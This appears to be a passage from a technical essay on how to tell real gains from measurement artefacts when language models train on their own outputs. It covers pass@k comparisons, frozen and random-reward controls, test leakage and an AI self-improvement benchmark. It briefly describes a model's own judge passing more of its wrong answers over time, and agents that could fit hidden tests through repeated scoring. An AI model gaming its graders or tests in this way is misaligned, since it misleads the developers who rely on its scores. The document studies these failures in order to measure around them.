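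Cynthia Dwork and colleagues analysed this kind of reuse in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), they proposed Thresholdout, a program through which the developer accesses the held-out data. If a result on the held-out data is close to the result on the training data, the program returns the training result, which reveals very little about the held-out questions. If the two differ noticeably, it returns the held-out result with random noise added.

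*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a simpler rule for competitions, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) sets out its steps. The program starts with a recorded error of 100% and measures each submission's error on the test. If this error is lower than the record by more than a fixed margin, the program publishes it as the new record. Otherwise it shows the old record again. For example, with a record of 40% and a margin of 1 point, a submission with an error of 39.5% gets back "40%". Most answers therefore reveal almost nothing, and the guesser has little to combine. The rule keeps only the leading score accurate, which is usually the score people care about.

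Reusing test data seems to have done little harm in ordinary machine learning competitions. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues reported little evidence of substantial overfitting after comparing public leaderboard scores with scores on data kept back until the end in more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Competitors usually try to build models that work on new data, and many of the tests are large.

Selection can inflate scores much more in an automatic loop with a small selection set. In Hu and Tang's pre-registered greedy runs, the extra inflation of the selection score with 16 questions averaged 7.6 points over the first three generations and 13.6 points after the tenth. With 256 questions, it grew from 0.0 to 1.7 points. A test with a few hundred questions can thus be used to select among 80 candidates with fairly little inflation, but a gain of 1 or 2 points may still come entirely from selection.

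## Better odds on old problems, or new problems solved

A model's true accuracy can rise because it solves problems it never solved before, or because it more often solves problems it already got right now and then. One attempt per question can't distinguish these cases. Suppose a model solves an easy question in 30% of its attempts and a hard one in 2%, for an average pass@1 of 16%. After training, it solves the easy question in 80% of its attempts and never solves the hard one, so pass@1 rises to 40%. But the starting model scores higher on pass@128, the chance of solving a question at least once in 128 attempts. It almost certainly solves the easy question and has a 92% chance of solving the hard one, for an average of 96%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

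Researchers therefore compare the two models' pass@k over a range of k. If the starting model catches up with more attempts, training mainly improved the odds of solving problems that model could already solve, as the sharpening account predicts. If the trained model stays ahead, it may be solving problems that the starting model can't.

A starting model can sometimes solve a problem that it usually gets wrong. In Wilson and colleagues' majority-vote run, training corrected the majority answer on 13 of 66 hard problems. But a model's majority answer can be wrong even when 30% of its attempts are right, if 40% of them share one wrong answer. A corrected problem counts as newly solved only if the starting model never solved it, and a wrong majority answer doesn't show that. Du and colleagues checked this for their small Qwen model and found that, within 64 attempts, the starting model could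 solve all 29 of the problems that training fixed. Even a model that fails 128 times in a row could have a true solve rate of up to about 2.3%.

### Ahead at one attempt, behind at many

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The rewards came from reference answers or running the programs. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

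In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
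| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 rose at every measurement while pass@256 fell. On problems the model had not practised, pass@256 fell 5.2 points, so the final model solved about 43 fewer problems than the starting model when both had 256 attempts. Most of the later improvement in pass@1 was on the practised problems, where it rose 16.4 points between steps 150 and 450, compared with 3.2 points on the others.

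Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems and a trained version solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. In a published sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the starting model's successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed 12 problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and the pattern remained. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. Leaving out one ambiguous case, the starting model had at least one valid solution to 5 of 6 problems and the trained model to 4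 of 6. The programming results were similar, and programs are much harder to get right by guessing because they have to pass several checks.

Training also makes a model's answers less varied, which reduces the benefit of extra attempts. When the trained model's temperature was raised until its answers were about as varied as the starting model's, its results improved slightly, but the gap did not close. In contrast, a model fine-tuned on reasoning written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead of its starting model at every number of attempts. Outside solutions can evidently add abilities that practice on a model's own answers did not.

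### How solid the crossings are

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tested whether crossings like these could be due to chance. Pass@100 and pass@101 use almost the same answers, so a long stretch in which the trained model trails is little more convincing than a single point. Yang calculated a margin of error for the whole curve at once and counted a crossing only if the trained model was clearly ahead at some number of attempts and clearly behind at a larger one.

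Yang retested four of the trained models behind Yue and colleagues' finding, with 128 attempts at each of 1,000 problems. All four visibly fell behind their base models, at between 25 and 74 attempts, but the deficit was not statistically significant for three of them. The fourth model's deficit was narrowly significant, but not after correcting for the number of models tested. The deficits may still be real, since small ones are hard to detect. Yang estimates that reliably detecting a deficit of 0.9 points in one of the other models would take about 8,000 problems.

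The limit on response length affected the results as much as chance did. A limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of the starting model's answers but only 12.2% of those from the trained model, DeepScaleR-1.5B. Under that limit, the trained model led by 19.1 points at one attempt and never fell behind with more attempts. With about 32,000 tokens, its lead at one attempt shrank to 7.6 points, so the shorter limit accounted for more than half of the original lead. The trained model also clearly fell behind at larger numbers of attempts.

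Yang then gave four trained models 1,060 new competition problems with the longer limit.

| Trained model | Lead over starting model, 1 attempt | Lead over starting model, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points |

The two smaller models fell behind by too much to attribute to chance, while neither of the larger models clearly did. So crossings occur, but not always, and these deficits were small compared with the gains at one attempt.

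### Longer training and less familiar tasks

ProRL's developers trained it for much longer than usual and argued that prolonged training lets a model solve new problems. Yang's results count against this for competition mathematics, where ProRL had the largest lead at one attempt and the largest deficit at 128 attempts. Training may have let ProRL solve some new problems, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number that it could solve before.

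*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports another long run that looks more favourable. Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained for 8,000 updates with the standard GRPO algorithm, and over five tests its pass@1 rose from 19.2% to 42.6% and its pass@32 from 62.7% to 69.4%. The gain was much smaller at 32 attempts, however, and the comparison stopped there. In one set of Yang's experiments, which went up to 4,096 attempts, four trained models fell behind only at around 200 attempts.

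The best evidence of newly solved problems comes from outside competition mathematics. *AuXSpec* (2026) trains a model to write formal specifications, which state precisely what a program should do. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 27 billion weights, continued with reinforcement learning, and gave both versions up to 256 attempts at each of 300 problems. Both versions solved 256 of the problems, and neither solved 10. Reinforcement learning added 33 solved problems and lost 1, a split far too uneven to be chance. The fine-tuned version's deficit shrank from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so it might solve some of the 33 with more attempts. Even so, its pass@256 was below the reinforcement-learning version's pass@8.

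*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) studies tasks where a model acts, receives the result and acts again. It reports that trained models continued to outperform their starting models as the number of attempts grew, under three training algorithms.

A model's familiarity with a subject may explain part of the difference. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that the pass@k curves crossed on AIME, while training expanded the set of logic puzzles that the same model could solve. The researchers suggest that pretraining covers such puzzles less than it covers mathematics, leaving more for later training to add. They also warn that pass@k depends on the sampling settings.

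### Why hard problems drop out

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every attempt in the group fails. If the model's solve rate on a problem is 1%, a group of 16 attempts contains a right answer only 15% of the time, and if the rate is 0.1%, less than 2%. The model therefore learns least from the problems it rarely solves, even though they would extend its abilities the most.

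Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, added a small amount of outside help to reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems that the model solved rarely or not at all, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to them, and returned to reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models and three tests, pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the starting models', compared with 0.5 points below after reinforcement learning alone.

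A lack of training signal explains why a model doesn't learn to solve hard problems, but not why it stops solving problems it used to solve. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, found that these losses were concentrated on problems the starting model rarely solved. When Zhou kept the model close to its original behaviour on those problems and trained normally on the rest, both pass@1 and success over many attempts improved compared with ordinary training.

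Yang found that training helped with hard problems on average but hurt performance on some of them. The starting model solved two AIME 2024 problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL training, it solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. When both models were given many attempts, the trained model fell behind the starting model because of the 2–3% of previously solved problems that it no longer solved in any attempt. It nearly always finished its answers to these problems, but it kept reaching the same wrong answer, often the starting model's most common mistake. It still failed on most of them when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from.

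### Self-improvement reversal

The studies above mostly measure one continuous training run, but *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2025) examined loops with separate cycles. The researchers fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on a task's official training data, then ran up to four further cycles. In each cycle, the model wrote 50 answers to every training question, and the researchers sorted them into correct and incorrect using gold labels. One version fine-tuned the model on its correct answers. Another used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes correct answers more likely relative to incorrect ones. A third alternated between the two.

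Pass@1 generally rose and then levelled off after four or five cycles. On the GSM8K school mathematics test, the alternating method raised Mistral-7B's pass@1 from 61.8% to 72.8%. Wu and colleagues describe a "self-improvement reversal", in which other measures got worse as pass@1 rose.

They first collected the questions that the first fine-tuned Mistral model got wrong and a later one got right when each answered once. Given up to 64 attempts, the first model solved nearly all of them. This is consistent with better odds on old problems, but two things weaken the evidence. Some questions entered the set only because the first model had an unlucky attempt. The multiple-choice test has five options, so 64 guesses would almost always include the right one, and the results on mathematics and programming are therefore more informative.

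The answers also became more alike over the cycles. Wu and colleagues compared 50 answers to the same question and found that the variety of phrases, meanings and, in mathematics, equations fell among both correct and incorrect answers.

To test the models on unfamiliar problems, they took Mistral models trained on GSM8K and gave them algebra questions from the harder MATH test. Accuracy fell with repeated fine-tuning and with the alternating method, so the rise on GSM8K did not carry over. DPO was an exception, as its overall accuracy on the algebra questions rose. Wu and colleagues argue that this gain came from easier questions at the expense of harder ones, because the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened:

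relative gap = (accuracy on easiest − accuracy on hardest) / accuracy on easiest

But the gap can widen even when accuracy rises on both easy and hard questions, so a wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse at hard ones. If accuracy goes from 20% to 40% on the easiest questions and from 10% to 15% on the hardest, the relative gap grows from 0.50 to 0.63 because accuracy rose proportionally more on the easiest questions.

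### An untrained model that seems to learn

Counting the individual problems a model gains and loses reveals changes that an average hides, but these counts can also be wrong. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu and colleagues measured the errors using a frozen control, a copy of Qwen3-8B that received no further training. Because the copy never changed, any problem it seemed to gain or lose reflected measurement error.

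The trained copies went through three rounds of fine-tuning, each using 256 mathematics problems. At every checkpoint, Xu and colleagues took 128 random samples per test problem, plus one answer at temperature zero. They needed three tests to include enough problems the model already solved, to measure losses, and enough it didn't, to measure gains. The untrained model already solved about 170 of the 200 problems they took from MATH-500, but only 8 of the 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026. The third test had 1,163 problems from the MATH collection, chosen because the model solved them in roughly half of its attempts.

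When scored on one temperature-zero answer per problem, the frozen model seemed to learn 6 of the 200 MATH-500 problems and lose 9. A study without a frozen control could have attributed these changes to training. The model's solve rate on one problem counted as lost was 89.8% both times, while its solve rate on one counted as learned fell from 13.3% to 2.3%.

The main cause was the batching effect described earlier. Sending requests one at a time reduced the number of changed final answers, whether right or wrong, from 25 to 5. In a geometry problem, the frozen model's two responses were identical for the first 1,523 characters, but one ended with the correct answer of 180 degrees and the other with 120. The five remaining changes may come from other customers' requests, since the researchers used a commercial service.

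Solve rates gave a much steadier measure. Xu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least 59% of the 128 samples were right and as unsolved if fewer than 41% were. A problem in between kept its previous status or, at the first checkpoint, was classified by whether its solve rate was above or below 50%. By this rule, none of the 200 problems went from unsolved to solved for the frozen model, and one went from solved to unsolved. Of the 1,163 problems, 0.8% changed status, compared with 18.9% when single answers were used.

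### Testing for newly solved problems

Other researchers have counted a problem as newly solved, or "expanded", if the starting model fails every attempt and the trained model succeeds at least once. In its first evaluation, the frozen model failed all 128 attempts at each of 25 AIME problems. In its second, it solved 7 of them exactly once each in 128 attempts, a false expansion rate of 28%. Such successes are expected because a problem with a true solve rate of 0.5% has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts and a 47% chance of being solved at least once in the next 128.

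Requiring two successes removes all seven, but false cases still get through in other comparisons. Xu and colleagues had eleven separate evaluations of the untrained model, since every training run began with one. Comparing each with every other gave 110 pairs, and the average false rate was 17.6% with one success required and 5.8% with two. One majority-vote run had a rate of 4.8% under the two-success rule, no better than the untrained model. The false rate came close to zero only when the rule required five successes. Measuring the false rate also takes many repeats, because with four evaluations instead of eleven, the estimate for the two-success rule could be anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%.

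They therefore replaced the rule with a statistical test for each problem. It combines all eleven evaluations of the untrained model, 1,408 attempts per problem, and compares them with the trained model's 128. Suppose the untrained model never solved a problem and the trained one solved it twice. If training had changed nothing, the two successes could have fallen anywhere among the 1,536 attempts. The chance that both fell among the trained model's 128 is

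(128 / 1,536) × (127 / 1,535) = 0.7%

A single success would fall in the trained model's evaluation 8% of the time by chance, so it is weak evidence of improvement. Combining the untrained evaluations makes the test much more sensitive. With only one of them, the trained model would need seven successes on a problem to show improvement. The researchers also corrected for testing 60 problems at once. When they held out each of the eleven untrained evaluations in turn and treated it as the trained model's, the test found no improved problems.

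### Self-training beside an external teacher

Xu and colleagues used this test to compare training on the model's own solutions with training on solutions from a much larger teacher model, gpt-oss-120b. They included the teacher to show that the test could detect progress on hard problems if any occurred. All the runs used the same stream of problems and similar numbers of training solutions, about 205 to 250 per round. Before this training, the model's accuracy on AIME was about 18%.

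| Solutions used for training | Change in AIME accuracy, in points | Rarely solved problems that improved, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Own, matching the majority vote (three seeds) | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Own, matching the gold label (STaR) | +1.8 | 2 |
| External teacher's, matching the gold label (three seeds) | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |
| None (frozen control, eleven evaluations) | not applicable | 0 each time |

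The three majority-vote runs differed only in their seed, yet one of them lowered accuracy. A developer who ran only the first could have reported a gain of 3.3 points.

The 22 rarely solved problems are those that the untrained model got right at most 5 times in 1,408 attempts. The teacher helped with many of them, but self-training helped with very few. Even after allowing for each method's gain on the other problems, the teacher raised the odds of success on the rarely solved ones about 6.8 times as much as STaR did, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 13. The majority-vote runs did not clearly differ from STaR in this respect.

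The result is inconclusive for the ten problems that the untrained model never solved. Across all the seeds, the teacher improved five of them and self-training improved two, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.35). Xu and colleagues also write that no self-trained model solved any of the ten more than once in 128 attempts. That conflicts with their own results, which count two of the ten as improved, because an improvement requires at least two successes. Their stronger finding therefore concerns problems the model rarely solves, rather than these ten.

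The training lasted only three rounds, or roughly 270 steps, and adjusted only a small set of added weights. The practice problems were much easier than AIME. STaR kept solutions to most of them, so the model largely practised what it could already do. A loop that selected harder problems might do better. All the trained models were versions of Qwen3-8B. The experiment is good evidence that a short loop like this adds little on very hard problems, but it doesn't show what longer or better-designed loops can do.

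### Problems lost while the average rises

On the 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, STaR raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 60.6%. The trained model gained 149 problems that the untrained model had not solved and lost 106 that it had. Majority-vote fine-tuning raised accuracy to 59.0%, gaining 145 problems and losing 88. The frozen model, evaluated as many times as the trained ones, typically gained 10 and lost 8, so measurement error explains only a small part of the losses.

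A lost problem is one that the model now usually gets wrong, though it may still solve it sometimes. But many of the declines were large. In 20 comparisons, the frozen model's solve rate never changed by more than 23.4 points on any problem. The trained models' solve rates fell by more than that on 58 of the 106 problems lost under STaR and on 60 of the 88 lost under majority voting.

One of the lost problems asks for 199 in binary and then for the number of ones minus the number of zeros. The untrained model got this right in 104 of 128 attempts. After majority-vote training, it was right in only 8. In one failed attempt, it converted the number correctly to 11000111 but counted six ones instead of five. A majority vote would now reinforce the mistake. A typical gain also involved one small step. In a problem about marbles, the untrained model often added 239, 174 and 83 and got 500 instead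 of 496. It was right in 24 of 128 attempts before training and in all 128 after STaR.

These counts don't measure a general rate of forgetting, because Xu and colleagues chose problems that could easily be gained or lost. The problems also come from a public training set that Qwen3-8B had probably seen, so the model may have memorised the answers to some of the problems it lost. The balance of gains and losses also varied between runs. On a subset of 175 problems, the three majority-vote runs gained 20, 19 and 18 and lost 11, 29 and 24. STaR gained more than it lost with all three seeds.

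A limit on response length can also create false losses. The model trained on the teacher's solutions seemed to lose the most problems, 177 of the 1,163, while gaining 161. But it had picked up the teacher's long-winded style. After one round, 65.3% of its answers hit the limit of 2,048 tokens, up from 16.5% before training, and the grader marked answers wrong if they stopped before reaching a conclusion. Among the answers that finished, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%. This probably overstates the improvement, since answers to easier problems are more likely to fit within the limit. Xu and colleagues excluded this model's losses from their conclusions. The two self-trained models hit the limit about as often as before training, so their losses still count.

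Xu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with majority-vote rewards, which is closer to the original TTRL. In the AIME runs, the model ended up repeating itself endlessly with all three seeds, after one, two or three rounds. In one run, the majority vote used as the training signal became more accurate just before the end, rising from 77.9% to 85.1% on the training problems, even as the share of test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

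On an unfamiliar test of general knowledge, there was no sign of the decline that Wu and colleagues had seen in algebra. In three runs on the same checkpoints, STaR gained 6.3, 7.0 and 2.0 points, and majority-vote training gained 10.6, 2.0 and 1.5. The models didn't change between runs, so the spread comes from measurement alone. A single run could have put the majority-vote gain at 10.6 points, more than five times the gain in either of the other two.

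## An experiment that separates the explanations

A developer can test the rival explanations in one study by training several copies of the same starting model, changing one thing in each copy, and giving every copy the same tests. In this example, the training loop has three cycles. In each cycle, the model answers 2,000 practice questions 16 times each. Answers that match the majority get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the answers that got a 1. The study has six versions of this loop, called arms.

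| Arm | Answers it trains on | What decides which answers it trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Self-trained model | Its own, new in every cycle | Majority vote |
| Frozen control | None | Not applicable |
| Random-reward control | Its own, new in every cycle | The vote's rewards, shuffled among each question's answers |
| Gold-label arm | Its own, new in every cycle | An answer key |
| Other-model arm | A similar model's | Majority vote among that model's answers |
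| Round-one arm | The starting model's, in all three cycles | Majority vote |

If 10 of the 16 answers to a question agree, the self-trained model trains on those 10. The random-reward control trains on a random 10, of which about 6 come from the majority. When all 16 agree, shuffling the rewards changes nothing, so only questions with split votes can show how much voting helps. The developer should report how many questions had split votes.

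Everything else about the trained arms should match. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), for example, tested whether a set of corrections had special value as training text by replacing each one with a correct solution from the starting model. It kept the same questions, batch size, number of updates, training schedule and length cap, and used three seeds chosen in advance. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) also matches the amount of training, but its control trains on text that didn't come from the model. A developer could add an arm like this to measure what further training does when none of the text is the model's own.

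Few published studies combine such controls. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies whose authors described their systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 60% tested the result on tasks not used for selection, 37% compared it with a baseline given equal resources, 22% evaluated at least two full runs of the loop, and 19% had a control with random or missing feedback. An AI assistant did most of the classification. In a random sample that people also checked, only 45% of such studies tested the result on tasks not used for selection, so the 60% is probably too high.

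The gold-label arm shows how much the loop could gain from correct feedback. If even gold labels don't help, the practice questions or the training method may be the problem, and the study can't show much about the votes. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, solved 31.0% of the puzzles before training. One round of training raised this to 40.7% when the model judged its own solutions and to 46.6% when they were checked against gold labels. Self-judging therefore produced about 60% of the gold-label gain. There was no random-reward control, so some of either gain could be a general effect of training.

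### Whether the answers have to be the model's own

To show that a model benefits specifically from its own outputs, the developer has to compare learning from them with learning from another model's outputs. The other model should be about as accurate on the practice questions, because a much stronger one would bring in outside knowledge, as the external teacher did in Xu and colleagues' study.

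The two sets of training answers should also be about equally familiar to the model. In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) fine-tuned small models on solutions written by people or by larger language models. Mistral-7B solved 41.3% of school mathematics problems before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 1,000 solutions, it solved 43.4% with those written by people, 59.7% with those from GPT-4, and 58.6% with those from Claude. More detailed explanations don't seem to be the whole reason, because longer step-by-step solutions from GPT-4 gave a slightly lower score, 57.4%. Ren and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to familiarity. Before fine-tuning, the small models assigned higher probabilities to text from language models, including models other than themselves, than to text written by people.

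A model may learn well from its own answers because their style is familiar. The developer can control for this by choosing answers from the other model that are similar to the self-generated ones in perplexity, length and accuracy. If training on these answers raises scores as much as training on the self-generated ones, the answers helped, but they didn't have to be the model's own.

In *A Model Can Help Itself*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own unfiltered answers, initially sampled at a low temperature, and it reached 65.0% on MATH-500. They also froze a copy after 300 rounds of this training and used its answers to train a fresh copy of the original model, which reached 64.9%. The fresh copy learned about as well from answers it hadn't written, although they came from a trained version of the same model.

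### Whether the later cycles matter

The round-one arm gets as much training as the self-trained model, but all of its training text comes from the starting model. The starting model should generate enough answers for all three cycles before training begins, because training three times on one batch would also test the effect of repetition.

In a similar comparison by Li and colleagues, a student trained on new answers from the frozen starting model scored 40.7% on MATH-500, 24 points below the model that kept training on answers from its updated self. Much of that gap may come from the temperature, which rose to 1 during training. At that temperature, training on the starting model's answers makes the student write as the starting model normally does, which would undo earlier gains. With the temperature fixed at 0.3, the student trained on the starting model's answers scored 50.2%, and the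 one trained on the improved copy's answers scored 67.1%.

The improved copy was still a better teacher by 17 points, partly because it finished its answers more often. On a sample of practice questions, it was right 49.4% of the time and the starting model 37.2%, but the grading program could find a final answer in 95.1% of the improved copy's responses and only 81.1% of the starting model's. Among responses with a readable answer, accuracy was about 52% for the improved copy and 46% for the starting model, so readability explains roughly half of the 12-point difference in the accuracy of the training text.

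Updating the teacher further made little difference. Li and colleagues continued training from the 300-round checkpoint. The model reached 67.8% when it kept learning from its latest version and 66.0% when it kept learning from the frozen checkpoint.

Qi and colleagues also found that most of the improvement came early. The first round raised Gemma's accuracy from 31.0% to 40.7%. They tried several thresholds for how sure the model had to be of its judgments, and the best result after two rounds was 43.3%. A third round starting from that model ended at 44.1% (the best result after three rounds), 42.5% or 40.4%, depending on the threshold, so there is little sign that it helped. Each round also gave the model more training, and only a round-one arm could separate the effect of that training from the effect of newer answers.

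A developer may make the stronger claim that the loop becomes better at producing improvements. Testing this means running an early and a late version of the loop on the same starting model with the same resources. Higher scores from the late version aren't enough to support the claim without this comparison, because the late version normally works on a model that has already changed. Of the 26 studies in Chen and colleagues' audit that claimed a better improvement procedure, only 4 made the comparison.

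### Old and fresh questions

Every arm gets two tests, one with the old questions that the developer has used throughout the loop and one with fresh questions written after the newest training data. The fresh questions match the old ones in subject, format and difficulty.

Human solve rates and the results of models trained before the old test came out are safer for matching difficulty than the starting model's solve rates. Leaked answers raise the starting model's rates on the old questions, so matching to those rates would make the fresh questions too easy. A developer who writes a whole new test can instead split it at random, use one half during the loop and withhold the other. This makes the halves equally difficult on average, but comparing them can't reveal leaks in an older public test.

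The table shows what to expect if a single explanation accounts for the whole rise on the old questions.

| Explanation | Frozen control | Random-reward control | Self-trained model on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in the evaluation | Varies about as much as the self-trained model | Varies about as much | No consistent gain |
| Changed prompt or grader | Rises about as much on the old questions | Rises about as much on the old questions | No gain if all arms take the test under the same conditions |
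| Leaked test questions | No change | May rise on the old questions | Little or no gain |
| General effect of training | No change | Rises about as much on both tests | Gains no more than the random-reward control |
| Selection of the best result | No change if nobody selects among its scores | Rises if the developer selects its best result too | Little or no gain |
| Information in the feedback | No change | Rises less than the self-trained model | Gains more than the random-reward control |

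### A worked result

Suppose the study produces the following average gains, in percentage points.

| | Old questions | Fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-trained model | 12 | 5 |
| Random-reward control | 7 | 1 |
| Frozen control | 1 | 0 |
| **Drift or chance** (frozen control) | 1 | 0 |
| **General effect of training** (random-reward minus frozen) | 6 | 1 |
| **Effect of the feedback** (self-trained minus random-reward) | 5 | 4 |

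On the old questions, the frozen control gained 1 point, so the developer attributes 1 of the 12 points to drift or chance. The random-reward control gained 7 points, and the additional 6 are the general effect of training. The remaining 5 points depend on which answers the votes rewarded. On the fresh questions, the same subtraction leaves 4 of the 5 points that depend on the votes.

On the new questions, the general effect falls from 6 points to 1, while the effect of the feedback hardly changes. Most of the general effect is therefore specific to the old questions, and memorised answers are a likely cause. Better formatting would have helped on both tests, since they use the same answer format. The developer could fairly report that feedback from the model's own votes raised accuracy on new questions by about 4 points, a third of the headline gain of 12.

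Suppose that on the fresh questions the gold-label arm gains 9 points, the other-model arm 5 and the round-one arm 4. Subtracting the random-reward control's 1-point gain leaves 4 points for the votes and 8 for gold labels, so the votes provide half the benefit of gold labels. A similar model's answers work as well as the model's own. Using newer answers in later cycles adds only 1 point, which is too little to distinguish from chance in a study of realistic size.

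### When the subtraction goes wrong

Subtraction assumes that the effects add, but they can multiply. Suppose a grading program can read half of a model's answers and 60% of the readable ones are right, for a score of 30%. Training makes every answer readable, and feedback raises accuracy to 80%, so the final score is 80%. The random-reward control learns only the formatting and scores 60%, so subtraction credits the feedback with 20 points. Without the formatting improvement, the same feedback would have added only 10 points, because half of the answers would still have been unreadable. Both figures are correct: the first is the effect of feedback when every answer is readable, and the second is its effect when half are. Reporting readability separately from accuracy on the readable answers avoids the ambiguity.

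The rewards in the random-reward control must also neither help nor harm the model. Suppose the control's 7-point gain on the old questions combines 9 points from better formatting with a loss of 2 points because random rewards reinforced some bad answers. If the real rewards did no such damage, the effect of the feedback is 3 points, not the 5 that subtraction gives. The control may also learn something useful from its own text, so the subtraction measures only the value of the feedback.

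Errors in the control affect two results. If lucky training runs make the random-reward control score 2 points too high, the study overstates the general effect and understates the effect of the feedback by 2 points each. This is a good reason to give the control as many training runs as the self-trained model.

The old and fresh questions need to be equally difficult only for comparisons between the two tests. If the fresh questions are harder, the self-trained model's lead over the control on them is still valid, because both models answered the same questions. But a smaller gain on the fresh questions than on the old ones would no longer be good evidence of leaks. A model might gain 12 points on a test where it starts at 60% and only 5 on one where it starts at 10%, even if neither test leaked.

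### Running the study

Before training starts, the developer should write down the main comparison, the number of runs, the checkpoint to test and the statistical analysis. The main comparison here is between the self-trained model and the random-reward control on the fresh questions, averaged over all runs, using the checkpoint from the end of the last cycle. Hu and Tang preregistered the plan for their main study of self-improvement loops. Several of their predictions failed, and the written plan made those failures easy to see.

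Deciding in advance to use the last checkpoint avoids the winner's curse. If a loop must select among candidates as it runs, the controls need the same selection rule and the same number of candidates. Chen and colleagues calculate that a loop trying 99 useless changes with independent errors ends up, on average, 2.5 standard deviations of the measurement error above its first score. A control with only one candidate would not show this false gain.

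Each arm needs several training seeds. Using the same seeds and question order in every arm removes some accidental differences. Every checkpoint should answer each test question many times, with the same prompt, temperature and length limit. The developer should save every response and record how many reach the length limit or lack a readable answer.

After the last cycle, one grader should score the responses from all arms and rounds together, in random order and without labels showing which model wrote them. If the grader is a language model, the developer can mix in responses that people have already scored, like Li's anchors. The grader must also be independent of the training rewards. Chen and colleagues describe a self-play experiment in which a model's own judge passed 72% of its answers at first and 94% later, while the share that matched the hidden correct answers stayed at 20%.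 Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers, so an answer key or a program that checks the answers is safer where possible.

The fresh questions are the final test, so nobody should see results on them until all training is finished. Every arm should then be tested at the same time. If the developer changes the loop after seeing the results, the new version needs a new final test.

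*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) presents a Scale Labs benchmark, released in December 2026, that uses several of these safeguards. Its 45 tasks measure how well AI agents can improve parts of the process for building AI systems. An agent gets a working baseline, a validation script it can run as often as it likes, and a fixed amount of computing time. When it finishes, the graders copy only its submission into a clean environment and score it on a hidden test. The score is how much of the gap between the baseline and the best possible result the agent closed. On a task where the baseline solves 11% of the problems, an agent that reaches 74% has closed 71% of the gap. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score, 29.7%.

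The hidden tests stop an agent from raising its score just by trying many versions on the validation questions. RSI Bench also reruns each baseline to measure how much its score varies, and checks that the grader rejects a submission that changes nothing. Each model's result is the average of three attempts at every task, not the best one, and attempts that make the baseline worse get negative scores. If those attempts counted as zero instead, random changes would get a positive average score.

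RSI Bench measures how much agents can improve a system, so it doesn't need the training controls that would show why a model improved. It also reuses its hidden tests for every new model on the leaderboard, so a developer who repeatedly adjusted an agent in response to its scores could slowly fit it to those tests. A final test used only once prevents this.

### How many questions and training runs

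Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point difference between the self-trained model and the random-reward control, at the usual 5% threshold. If one checkpoint from each arm answers every question once, the variance formula that Hu and Tang use for paired scores leads to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − Δ²) / Δ²

Here n is the number of questions, Δ is the true difference, and q is the share of questions on which the two checkpoints get different results. With Δ = 0.04 and q = 0.35, the test needs about 1,700 questions. Sampling 16 answers per question reduces that number to about 185, if solve rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and correlate at 0.9 between the checkpoints.

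That calculation covers only two particular checkpoints. To draw a conclusion about the training method, the developer has to allow for variation between training runs:

SE = √(V / n + 2σ² / m)

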